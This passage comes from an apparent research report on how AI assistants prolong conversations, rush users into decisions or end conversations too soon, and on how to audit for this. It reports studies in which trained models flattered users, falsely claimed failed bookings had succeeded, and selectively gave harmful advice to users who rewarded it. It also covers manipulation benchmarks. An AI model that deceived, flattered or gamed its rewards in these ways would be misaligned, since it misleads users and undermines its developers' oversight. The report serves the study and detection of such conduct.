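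Both arguments support continuing to bring up outside help but changing what the assistant says about it. Courses that train the public to help in a suicidal crisis teach them to find out what is keeping the person from getting help and to work on that. The chatbots asked about such barriers in only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help. An assistant could say that it will keep talking, ask what makes calling hard, and suggest something smaller, such as texting a friend or sitting near another person. It should bring up outside help again if the danger seems to grow. The user can still set the pace and choose whom to talk to, but the assistant doesn't have to be neutral about whether they stay alive.

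This approach would score poorly on the study's main measure. Counting stopped at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that paused to ask what was wrong with crisis lines, intending to come back to them, would count as having given up. The script also gave the same refusals whatever the chatbot wrote, whereas a real person might have explained their refusal or softened. The researchers tested the models without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps. The low scores therefore don't prove that a chatbot abandoned anyone, though its remarks about being the user's support are a bad sign.

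The chatbots persisted somewhat more when the danger was greater. When the user had disclosed an intention to act rather than a passive wish to be dead, the chatbots continued through 1.26 more refusals on average and were far more likely to bring up help again after the change of subject. But the choice of chatbot made much more difference than the level of danger.

### When the developer wants something else

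The recruitment firm that built the woman's assistant wants her to accept. The "No other objectives" rule doesn't prevent the assistant from pursuing that goal, because the rule forbids seeking revenue for companies that provide language models, and a developer's instruction is a legitimate source of goals.

Refusing a user's request because of a developer's instructions is often harmless. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to mention other stores. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant declines and offers to describe the shop's own. In another, an AI maths tutor has instructions to give only hints, and it keeps to them when a pupil tells it to ignore them and solve the problem. Neither refusal does harm, because the customer can see that she is dealing with a shop and the pupil benefits from the restriction.

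OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it believes that those who restrict users too much will lose business to competitors. That works for restrictions people notice. A customer who can't get an answer about returns will shop elsewhere, but the woman can't react to an instruction the recruiter has hidden from her. The Model Spec makes truthfulness and objectivity defaults that explicit instructions can override. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose, but that promise covers only its own products. It also says it will not let anyone use its models for manipulation. A developer may therefore ask for a favourable view of its product but not for manipulation, and the model has to distinguish between the two.

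Anthropic's constitution makes this distinction more explicitly. Companies that build on Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not direct it to act against them. Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should not pressure them against their interests with false urgency or threats, or by exploiting their emotions. The recruiter could therefore tell Claude to discuss only its own vacancies, but not to invent a Friday deadline.

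Leaving things out falls between these cases. If the assistant describes the salary in detail and never mentions her partner, it hasn't made anything up or threatened anyone. A human recruiter would do the same, but the woman would know whom the recruiter worked for. The assistant can tell her by saying, "I'm the recruiter's assistant, so I can tell you about the job, but I'd suggest talking to someone independent about whether to take it." The firm can still make its case, and she knows how much weight to give it. If the firm would object to that disclosure, it is probably relying on her not knowing whom the assistant works for.

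## How training creates these habits and how it can change them

The recruiter's assistant pushes for a yes because somebody told it to. An assistant can also acquire a push in training that nobody asked for. When a model's behaviour departs from what its developers and users want, researchers call that an alignment problem, and there is a fairly simple argument that steering toward or away from closure can become one:

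1. Training rewards a stand-in for the user's benefit, because nobody can measure the benefit itself in time.
2. The stand-in can favour a particular way of ending or prolonging conversations.
3. The user cannot see that it has done so.
4. The same small push recurs across a very large number of conversations.

If all this is true, a model can steer many people toward an outcome that neither they nor its developer chose. The argument doesn't show how large this risk is, which depends on how strongly real training rewards favour one kind of ending.

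### What training rewards

Developers can't wait to see whether the woman with the job offer got good advice, so they reward something they can measure soon after a reply, such as a rater's preference, a thumbs-up or another message from the user. These signs often accompany good advice, but not always. For example, users rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude more favourably than others.

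In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

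Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout. OpenAI had relied on users' approval both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the update, and was misled both times.

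OpenAI had made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But a model that urges people to act on impulse would push the woman to settle on whichever choice she favored at the moment. It would tell her to take the job if she leaned that way on Tuesday night, and to turn it down if she leaned against it on Wednesday.

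### A small weight on length

A reward can favour long or short conversations without anyone intending it. Suppose training gives each conversation the reward

R = B + λT

where B is the benefit to the user, T is the number of assistant turns, and λ is the weight on length. If λ is positive, longer conversations earn more. If it is negative, they earn less. The numbers below are invented.

| What the assistant does | B | T | R if λ = 0 | R if λ = 0.1 | R if λ = −0.2 |
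|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a full answer | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Teases, then gives the answer | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Answers a vague request at once | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Asks about the vague request first | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

When the request is clear, the assistant should give the full answer, but the teaser gets a higher reward if 0.9 + 3λ > 1.0 + λ, that is, if λ is above 0.05. When the request is vague, the assistant should ask first, but answering at once gets a higher reward if 0.6 + λ > 0.9 + 3λ, that is, if λ is below −0.15. Between those two values of λ, the better choice gets the higher reward in both cases.

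Developers rarely have to specify λ explicitly for training to have the same effect. If people tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave, replies that end a conversation will receive more reward, just as they would with a negative λ.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Something very similar happened at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's assistant on the heart emojis that users can add to a reply. Users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand, often as a friendly way to end the conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart.

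The researchers built a model to predict hearts and added its prediction to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared three versions of the assistant on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
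| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. When one user kept typing gibberish, the version with the largest weight repeatedly said goodbye.

The gain was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The paper's introduction credits the method with up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that achieved 28% scored 16% lower on helpfulness. Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week, but rewarding hearts produced a model that steered conversations toward an end.

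Another team at Meta worked in the opposite direction, with engagement as the stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators picking the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained a model to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes, and used its predictions to help select replies for further training, which works like a positive λ.

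Seven of the eight versions they released increased engagement in week-long tests, and the best raised use per active user by 19.4%. These results reflect the whole method, so they don't show how much the prediction contributed. People come to these characters for entertainment and may want more of it, but the team measured engagement, safety and how well characters kept to their descriptions, none of which shows whether people were glad they had stayed. Engagement was also hard to predict. One version scored unusually well with the model that predicted annotators' preferences, yet use per active user fell by 2.9%.

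Agreement can also be a way to retain users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for users' agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention achieved with a balanced mix of rewards. Rewarding signs of therapeutic progress barely changed predicted retention, although users showed more insight. Most of these results are predictions from a model of users, so they are better evidence of what a developer might be tempted to reward than of what people would do.

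### Learning to change the subject

Rewards from users can also produce deception. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book, say, a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user was sure about going to New York in such weather.

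The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them, for example by asking about the weather. A user would find this push toward closure very hard to recognise, because the question sounds considerate.

In a therapy-like setting, the researchers made only 2% of users respond well to encouragement of harmful habits. The model learned to identify those users from what it knew about them and gave the others ordinary advice. When it wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

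These experiments are now two years old, used small models and had conversations of only one or two turns. The researchers also wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what training can produce when some users do this, but not how many real users do. Still, the model deceived users without being told to, which is the part of the argument people tend to doubt.

In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) adjusted the internal activity of four models so that they kept asking clarifying questions instead of finishing. On two sets of ordinary questions, conversations with simulated users grew from about one assistant turn to between seven and ten on average, whatever the subject. The models therefore seem to contain a general tendency to prolong conversations that training could strengthen or weaken. But the researchers induced this behavior deliberately,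 and without the adjustment all four models nearly always answered in their first reply.

### What users can see

Some users do suspect that assistants are pushing them, so the premise that users can't see the push doesn't hold for everyone. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes users who blame sycophancy on human raters who reward agreement, or on a business decision to keep people engaged. A few stopped chatting with assistants and used them only for practical tasks.

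A user can't see the reply she would have got from a model trained with a different reward. If the assistant asks the woman about her partner, she can't tell whether it asks because the answer matters or because training rewarded questions slightly more. Any single goodbye looks normal, so someone would have to examine thousands of replies to find that goodbyes have become four times as common.

Developers can miss it too. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the models that Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse than before training, and the model that targeted 2% of users looked the same as the original.

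### How small pushes add up

The rise in goodbyes that Han and colleagues measured amounts to about 21,000 extra goodbyes per million replies. Most would do no harm. But suppose, hypothetically, that a push toward quick decisions changes the choice of one user in 10,000 each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, so 50,000 people would choose differently every week.

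Human advisers have bad habits too, and some advise many people. But one careers adviser rushes her clients while another lets them dither, so their faults partly cancel out. A single model has the same fault with everyone. For a given average effect, this makes the total harm more predictable and the fault easier for the developer to fix for everyone at once.

### Are these only habits of style?

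Many of these habits are harmless verbal tics, like the ones writers have and readers get used to. An unnecessary "Sending love!" hurts nobody. Meta's training made the assistant's replies more cheerful and added exclamation marks, and it would be silly to call that an alignment failure.

A habit is more than style if changing it would change what users learn or do. In an example from Han and colleagues, a user says that their day is going badly. The original model's reply and the reply more likely to receive a heart both offer to talk about it. The original ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the other ends with encouragement and a list of resources. Both are kind, but a user may be more likely to explain what is wrong if the reply ends with a question.

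The objection is stronger on the point that developers can correct such habits. Meta noticed the goodbyes and found that giving hearts less weight avoided the worst of them. But that habit was easy to measure by counting the word "bye". If a reward made an assistant slightly less likely to mention a reason to wait, developers would have no particular word to look for.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

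Ordinary preference training usually scores one reply at a time, so a complete-looking answer tends to beat a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by what happens next. They have the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply, and then average a reward over those continuations:

success at the task + a judge's score for interactivity − a penalty for length

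The penalty grows with the amount of text that the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1.

In one of their examples, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the assistant supplies finished code that also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. In another, it asks what the user needs. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply preferred the code, but the reward for the whole conversation was much higher for the question, because it led to a program that worked.

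Training a small Llama model this way raised its accuracy on hard maths problems from 11% to 16.5%. In a study with 201 people, those who wrote a document with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model, and took 10.4% less time.

The model also learned to ask when it didn't need to. On a separate test of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Some people in the study complained that it asked for information they had already given. Jo and colleagues complained that the same system asked too little in their writing and advice cases, where it often produced polished work before the user had thought the task through.

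The interactivity score is also a proxy. A judge might give high marks to an assistant that is merely chatty. The penalty would do little to prevent this because it depends on the amount of text rather than the number of turns, so three short teasers could incur a smaller penalty than one thorough answer.

### Rewarding discovery

CollabLLM's simulated users know what they want from the start, whereas *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains models to help users who don't. Each of its simulated users has a tree of preferences that runs from general to specific. A user who asks for a poem about an animal might later realise that it should be a pet, and then a cat. But the user can't ask for a cat until the assistant has mentioned one, shown one or offered something close, because people often learn what they want by seeing things they don't want.

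The reward for a reply is the number of preferences it helps the user discover, minus a penalty of up to 1 for excessive length. An extra turn earns nothing by itself, so a teaser that tells the user nothing new would earn no reward. This is a clear improvement on rewarding replies for getting the user to write back.

On creative writing tasks, the best version of a small Qwen model raised the discovery score from 35% to 45%, and its conversations used 40% less text. On technical writing, the trained Llama models did no better than the original. The study with people was encouraging but small, with 75 participants spread over three groups. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model, which is probably a difference of one person. Some participants found the options "overwhelming", and one complained that the assistant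 removed an idea it was supposed to adjust.

A harder problem is that these simulated users can discover only the preferences the researchers gave them, while real people may begin with no preference and adopt whatever the assistant suggests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an assistant more influence than their model allows for. If the woman hears that the new city has better schools and then says that schools matter to her, she may have discovered a preference she already had or picked up a new one from the assistant. A reward that counted newly stated preferences would reward the assistant equally in both cases.

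Both methods depend on simulated users, which differ from people in ways that affect closure:

- Their reluctance to leave, which *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) also notes, means that needless questions cost the assistant too little in training.
- *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found simulated users easier to satisfy than real ones, so a mediocre answer may look like a good place to stop.
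- In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulated users played by ordinary assistants revealed 70% to 77% of what they wanted in their first message. Real users revealed 56%. An assistant trained on such users would see less need to ask.

These errors run in different directions, but they may not cancel out. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with simulated users, tested those assistants with people, and concluded that the choice of simulator directly shapes the assistant people get.

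### Written rules

A developer can also tell the model how to behave, which is quick. When GPT-4o turned sycophantic, OpenAI changed its system prompt on a Sunday night and says that this reduced much of the harm before it restored the older version. But the company's Model Spec had already discouraged sycophancy. A written rule has little effect if the rewards in training favour breaking it and nobody tests whether the model complies.

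The same instruction can also affect two models differently. Kim and colleagues told both original models to help users work out what they wanted. Qwen offered concrete options and improved on creative writing. Llama mostly asked questions that users couldn't answer, and got worse. In the CollabLLM study, a model with written instructions to ask for clarification kept asking needless questions. Judging by the reported time savings, people took about 6% longer with it than with the model without those instructions.

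Rules can become part of the reward, as when Anthropic has a model grade Claude's replies against written principles. The rules then have more influence on Claude's behavior, but the grade is another proxy for a good reply, and a model can overdo a quality that earns high grades. Claude's bedtime messages may be an example.

### Making the user do some of the work

Developers can change the product without changing the model. Chen and Gero (2026) tested six ways of making a chatbot less convenient in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. One version replied only with questions. Another gave one sentence at a time, and a third blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at once. Twenty-four people used each version to write short paragraphs.

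All six versions made people feel that the writing was more their own. People rated their ownership at 2 out of 5 on average with the ordinary chatbot, and the version that only asked questions raised that by 2.25 points. They also remembered much more of what they had written with that version. But every version added work, and all six took longer on average than writing with no chatbot. One person got around a minimum prompt length by typing repeated letters. Another, who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts, found the constant questions frustrating.

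It seems to help if the obstacle disappears once the user has done some thinking. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write about the four-day working week and then look for errors in AI-written passages. Some had a chatbot that would only guide them until their draft contained a position and a reason for it, after which it would also write text. Others had the same chatbot but had to wait as long as someone in the first group had taken, whatever they wrote.

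People who unlocked the chatbot through their own writing sent it more prompts than people who only waited for it. They also checked the passages faster and were about as good at spotting which ones contained errors. This comparison is less secure because the researchers recruited the waiting group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Compared with people who had a normal chatbot from the start, those who wrote first spent longer writing and less time checking, and the total time did not differ significantly.

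For the job offer, an assistant could ask the woman which way she is leaning, and why, before it gives an opinion. This would make it harder for the assistant to decide for her. But she should be able to skip the question, which would be tiresome if she had just spent forty minutes explaining her answer. Requiring her to respond would also let the assistant control the pace of the conversation.

### Does removing one habit produce its opposite?

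Training a model out of one habit often pushes it too far toward the opposite one. Kim and colleagues classified each turn by whether the assistant worked on a single version or opened up alternatives. The original Qwen model worked on a single version in all three turns in 91% of the three-turn sequences they examined. After they trained it to imitate good conversations, it offered alternatives or questions in all three turns in 43% of sequences. OpenAI may have had similar trouble with ChatGPT. It promised fewer dead ends in the same month that users complained about teasers.

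If training measured B perfectly, the developer could set λ to zero and the problem would disappear. But raters often undervalue a question because it looks like an unfinished answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they score an immediate answer to a vague request at 0.8 when it is worth 0.6, and asking first at 0.7 when it is worth 0.9. The model will answer too soon. To correct this, the developer adds a bonus for longer conversations. Asking first now wins once λ exceeds 0.05, but above that same value the teaser also beats the full answer, so no value of λ gets both cases right.

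A better solution is to improve the estimate of B, so that training rewards a question more only when it helps. CollabLLM and DiscoverLLM both try to do this, and the results suggest that overcorrection can be avoided. When Kim and colleagues further trained their model by comparing better and worse replies at the same point in a conversation, it switched between exploring and finishing much more evenly and helped users discover more.

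Developers can catch an overcorrection only if they test cases that call for the new behavior and cases that don't. If Wu and colleagues had tested CollabLLM only on ambiguous questions, its new habit of asking for clarification would have seemed to have no drawbacks.

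## How to audit an assistant for steering

An outsider who suspects that an assistant hurries users or keeps them talking has to look for evidence in its replies. Several existing tests for manipulation and dark patterns might help, but most are designed to find attempts to prolong conversations or mislead users. Hardly any would detect an assistant that told the woman with the job offer to go to bed, or drafted her acceptance before she had decided.

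### What the dark pattern benchmarks count

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts covering six dark patterns: promoting the developer's products, user retention, flattery, posing as human, producing harmful content, and changing a text's meaning while rephrasing it. The researchers wrote sample prompts for each category and had language models generate more. Each model answered each prompt once, and three language models judged the replies. On average, models showed the dark pattern being tested in 48% of all replies and in 77% of replies to the user retention prompts.

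The 77% score for "user retention" is less alarming than it sounds, because the category measures attempts to foster a sense of friendship and the prompts ask for friendship. In one, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks the model to chat for a while, adding "i could really use a friend right now". A kind reply could easily count as a dark pattern. Since these users aren't trying to leave, the score doesn't show how a model responds to a goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues tested in companion apps.

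*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, ten categories and nearly 40 models. User retention was the most common pattern, at 72.4% in Chinese and 75.2% in English, although the average across categories was below 30%. A new category, "asymmetry abuse", is closer to what the recruiter's assistant does. It covers models that exploit what a user admits she doesn't know to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party. Models did this in 17.8% of replies.

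The two benchmarks give different results for the same models. GPT-4o showed user retention in 84% of its replies on DarkBench but in only 36% of its English replies on DarkBench+. For Llama 3 70B, the figure fell from 97% to 65%. The prompts and the judges had changed, and the version of GPT-4o may have changed too. We therefore can't infer from these percentages how often GPT-4o shows user retention in ordinary use.

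Kran and colleagues suggest training models against their benchmark. That might improve the models, but a good score afterwards could mean only that they had learned to handle the benchmark's 660 prompts.

### Engagement hooks in real conversations

*EUDAIMONIA* uses more realistic prompts. It searched 3.2 million messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and agreed to share, and kept 322 casual opening messages that had led ChatGPT to break one of the paper's rules. It then added 647 rewritten versions of similar messages. It tested 26 models and checked each reply only against the rules that its message was likely to make a model break, for 3,147 checks per model.

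Grok 3 broke the rules in 67.3% of the checks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Grok 4.7 in 13.8%. The checks covered nine rules, most of them about flattery or posing as human, so you can't tell from these totals which model is least likely to prolong a conversation. Models also break the rules less often in general than these totals suggest, because the researchers chose messages that tend to cause violations.

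The rule against engagement hooks covers only attempts to keep people talking or coming back beyond what they asked for. Like the other rules, it is a default that an informed adult can override, for example by asking for role-play. The assistant can therefore play a devoted companion for someone who asks for one, whereas DarkBench may penalise a model for friendliness that the user requested. It is less clear whether asking for a companion also means agreeing to one that begs the user to stay. Role-play is mentioned beside the rules on invented memories and feelings, but not beside the rule on hooks.

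They also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five exchanges in which ChatGPT's first reply had broken no rule. Testing only the first replies would have missed all 273 violations in ChatGPT's later replies, 126 of which were engagement hooks.

### Manipulation with a hidden goal

In *CogManip*, 13 models played the assistant in 1,000 scenarios, including consumer advice and life planning. Each scenario gives the assistant an objective hidden from the user. GPT-4o plays the user for four exchanges and also scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although its general ability is similar.

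False urgency is one of the tactics, so this test could catch an assistant that invented a deadline to get the woman to accept. But every conversation lasts exactly four exchanges, so the test can't show whether the assistant or the user would have ended it.

The judge also rated how well the simulated user resisted, and resistance fell sharply as manipulation scores rose (a correlation of about −0.89). This might mean that manipulation works, but the same model played the user and gave both ratings, so the correlation may reflect little more than consistency between its ratings.

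In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) give companies choosing a model a reason to doubt that one such test would identify the least manipulative one. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including bargaining, debating, selling a product and sorting email. They varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how useful manipulation would be. They scored the responses by fixed rules. In the sales setting, for example, a scripted buyer asks five factual questions, and a program compares the answers with the product's true record.

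The researchers ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of five settings, then compared the rankings in pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order in both settings, and −1 would mean the reverse order. The average correlation was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs had negative correlations. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative at selling.

With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely by chance, so no single pair is strong evidence. The average of the ten correlations is better evidence. Some of the disagreement may arise because, in a game about a shared fund, the researchers counted contributing little as manipulation, though a player could do that openly. The rankings also come from scenarios in which the models had permission to manipulate. Even so, a model's good behaviour in a sales test is a weak reason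 to trust it with career advice.

The email test that Zaman and colleagues used is worth copying. An assistant sorts 20 messages, and its instructions warn that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, count against its performance. The researchers measured how often it buried important messages on that topic, then subtracted how often it buried other important messages. This separates the effect of the incentive from poor sorting, because an assistant that is merely careless buries both kinds equally often and scores zero.

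### OpenAI's test of its own rules

A developer can also test whether a model follows the rules the company has published. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI used 596 short conversations to test 225 parts of its Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as following the rule. GPT-4o followed the rules 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Instant 82%, GPT-5.3 Instant 84%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%.

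The model that did the grading got the highest score. This doesn't prove that it favoured itself, but OpenAI could find out by repeating the test with another company's model as the grader.

An overall score reveals little about any one habit. In March 2026, OpenAI promised to reduce GPT-5.3 Instant's teasers after users complained. That same month, it published test results in which the model still scored slightly higher than GPT-5 Instant. The test had fewer than three prompts for each part of the Model Spec, so it could hardly have measured a habit like this. Guo and Wolfe call the test a "low-resolution view" and plan to add longer conversations.

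### A career chatbot that kept asking for a decision

The most direct evidence about pressing people to decide comes from a randomised trial of a career-planning chatbot. Young adults spent four days choosing a career goal, an obstacle to work on and some next steps. Some talked to the chatbot, which was built on GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions in an online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, chatbot users ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them.

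To find out why, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examined all 17,930 messages from both studies. The larger study instructed its chatbot to "keep the conversation moving", limit replies to one or two sentences, and finish by asking people to summarise their main themes. The chatbot followed the scripted ending in 98% of sessions and the length limit in 72% of replies. It did much worse with instructions about its manner. It praised people in 52% of its replies despite being told not to be overly agreeable, and raised a doubt or counterpoint in only 1.2% despite being told to ask gently challenging questions.

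The researchers also counted what they call closure moves, in which the chatbot asks someone to settle on one goal, obstacle, strategy or step. People in the larger study received about ten each. Of their answers, 15.3% were not decisions. Some people wanted to combine the options, and others said they didn't know. The chatbot nearly always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than others (3.82 on a five-point scale, compared with about 4.3).

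People who received more of these requests ended the study with more doubt about their plans, even after the researchers controlled for their initial doubt. This was the only reliable link in 32 tests on 107 people. Indecision could still explain it, because the chatbot asked undecided people more often and they may have grown more doubtful anyway. A better test would have the chatbot ask each question only once for a random half of its users.

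Nepal and colleagues recommend that an assistant accept "I'm not sure" as an answer and avoid praising an option while asking someone to choose. Both rules are easy to check in a transcript. If the woman with the job offer says she wants to ask her partner first, the assistant should not reply that the new job sounds perfect and ask whether she accepts.

The career study comes closest to measuring the habits in this report, but it covers only some of them.

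| Test | Prolonging the conversation | Pressing for a decision or next step | Ending the conversation too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | Only as friendliness | No | No |
| DarkBench+ | Only as friendliness | Partly, as self-interested advice | No |
| EUDAIMONIA | Yes | No | No |
| CogManip | Partly, as encouraging dependence | Yes, as false urgency or emotional blackmail | No |
| Zaman and colleagues | No | No | No |
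| Model Spec Evals | No separate score | No separate score | No separate score |
| Career chatbot study | No | Yes | No |

HumanAgencyBench also partly covers pressing for a decision, because it tests whether models leave important choices to users, but it looks only at single replies. None of these tests measures how often an assistant tries to end a conversation that the user wants to continue, so a model with Claude's habit of suggesting that users go to bed could do well on all of them.

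### Simulated users who rarely refuse

Most of these tests also give the assistant little chance to misbehave. If it writes only one reply, it can't ignore a refusal or repeat advice the user has already rejected. A longer test has almost the same weakness if the simulated user is agreeable.

Zhu and colleagues compared their simulated smokers, who refuse to discuss next steps too early, with ordinary simulated smokers who had the same backgrounds but no such rules. An AI counsellor instructed to argue with the smokers and confront them got a commitment from 89% of the ordinary smokers and none of those with the rules. A counsellor instructed to listen first got commitments from 94% and 23%, respectively. A test that used only the ordinary smokers would make confrontation look almost as effective as listening.

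The 0% is partly a result of the test's design, since the researchers wrote the rules that made the stricter simulated smokers refuse. A third counsellor succeeded with 99% of these smokers, but it received the information about their progress that controlled the simulation. An assistant whose developer knows the rules of a test can do well on it without being any better with real people.

Tests can also leave out part of the product. *EUDAIMONIA* sent each opening message without a system prompt. The system prompt for Claude's website and apps includes the instruction not to ask departing users to stay, so their users may see fewer hooks than the test suggests. The same model with a recruiter's system prompt might produce far more.

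### When the judge is wrong

Model judges make mistakes even on replies that people find easy to classify. In a check of 20 replies from *EUDAIMONIA*, two people agreed 95% of the time on whether a reply contained an engagement hook. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, agreed with them 82.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.5% and GPT-5.4 57.5%. In the main test, GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79% of the replies it checked for them, and Claude in 49%.

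Despite this, all three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order on the nine rules combined. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing models even when its percentages are unreliable.

Small changes in wording matter too. When the researchers rephrased opening messages without changing their meaning, the judge's verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons. Not all of these changes are the judge's mistakes, because a rephrased message gets a new reply, which may itself differ. But in a test with only a few prompts, slightly different wording could give quite different results.

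Errors do the most damage when the habit is rare. Suppose 2% of an assistant's conversations contain a push. A judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a push | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Contains no push | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27%, are correct. An auditor who reported the share of flagged conversations as the rate of steering would report 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

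If the auditor knows how often the judge errs, a standard correction recovers the true rate:

true rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) / (catch rate − false flag rate)

Here that is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed 5%. If the judge actually flags 6% of harmless conversations and the auditor still assumes 5%, the estimate rises to 3.2%. If the judge flags 4%, the estimate falls to 0.8%.

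The same errors can make the difference between two assistants look smaller than it is. If a second assistant pushes people in 4% of its conversations, twice the first assistant's rate, this judge would flag 8.4% of all its conversations, which is only a quarter more than the first assistant's share.

### A proposed audit

The audit proposed below combines methods from the studies above, but nobody has tested the whole procedure. An outsider could carry out the first three steps on most commercial models, but the last two need help from users or the company.

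| Step | Access needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Run paired conversations | Paid access to the model, with the ability to write the developer's instructions; an ordinary account for testing a finished product |
| 2. Count the pushes | The transcripts from step 1 |
| 3. Check the judge | The same transcripts and at least two people to label them |
| 4. Examine real logs | The company's records, or conversations that users donate |
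| 5. Follow up with users | Users' consent and a way to contact them; the company's help to compare versions at random |

**1. Paired conversations.** The two conversations in each pair are identical except for one fact. An auditor testing deference can vary what the user wants. In one version, a user writes that she wants to settle a question about a job tonight, and in the other she writes that she doesn't. The assistant should help her reach a decision more often in the first version. If it pushes for a decision equally often in both, it is ignoring what she wants.

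An auditor can test for a hidden interest by changing which choice benefits the company. One version of the developer's instructions might state that the company earns a fee if the woman accepts the job, and another that it earns the same fee if she stays where she is. Neither version tells the assistant what to recommend. If its advice shifts toward whichever choice earns the fee, the fee is influencing it. The auditor doesn't need to know which job is better, and won't mistake advice that is equally bad in both versions for manipulation.

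The simulated user should say "not yet" at fixed points and eventually say goodbye. The conversation should have no fixed length and should allow at least one more reply after the goodbye. The pairs should also cover several kinds of task, because of what Zaman and colleagues found about rankings. The auditor should keep some pairs private so that developers can't train on them.

Auditors need large samples to detect changes in rare habits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% of conversations, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 1,140 independent conversations in each version, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Repeating a handful of scenarios hundreds of times would not be enough, because the results might hold only for those scenarios.

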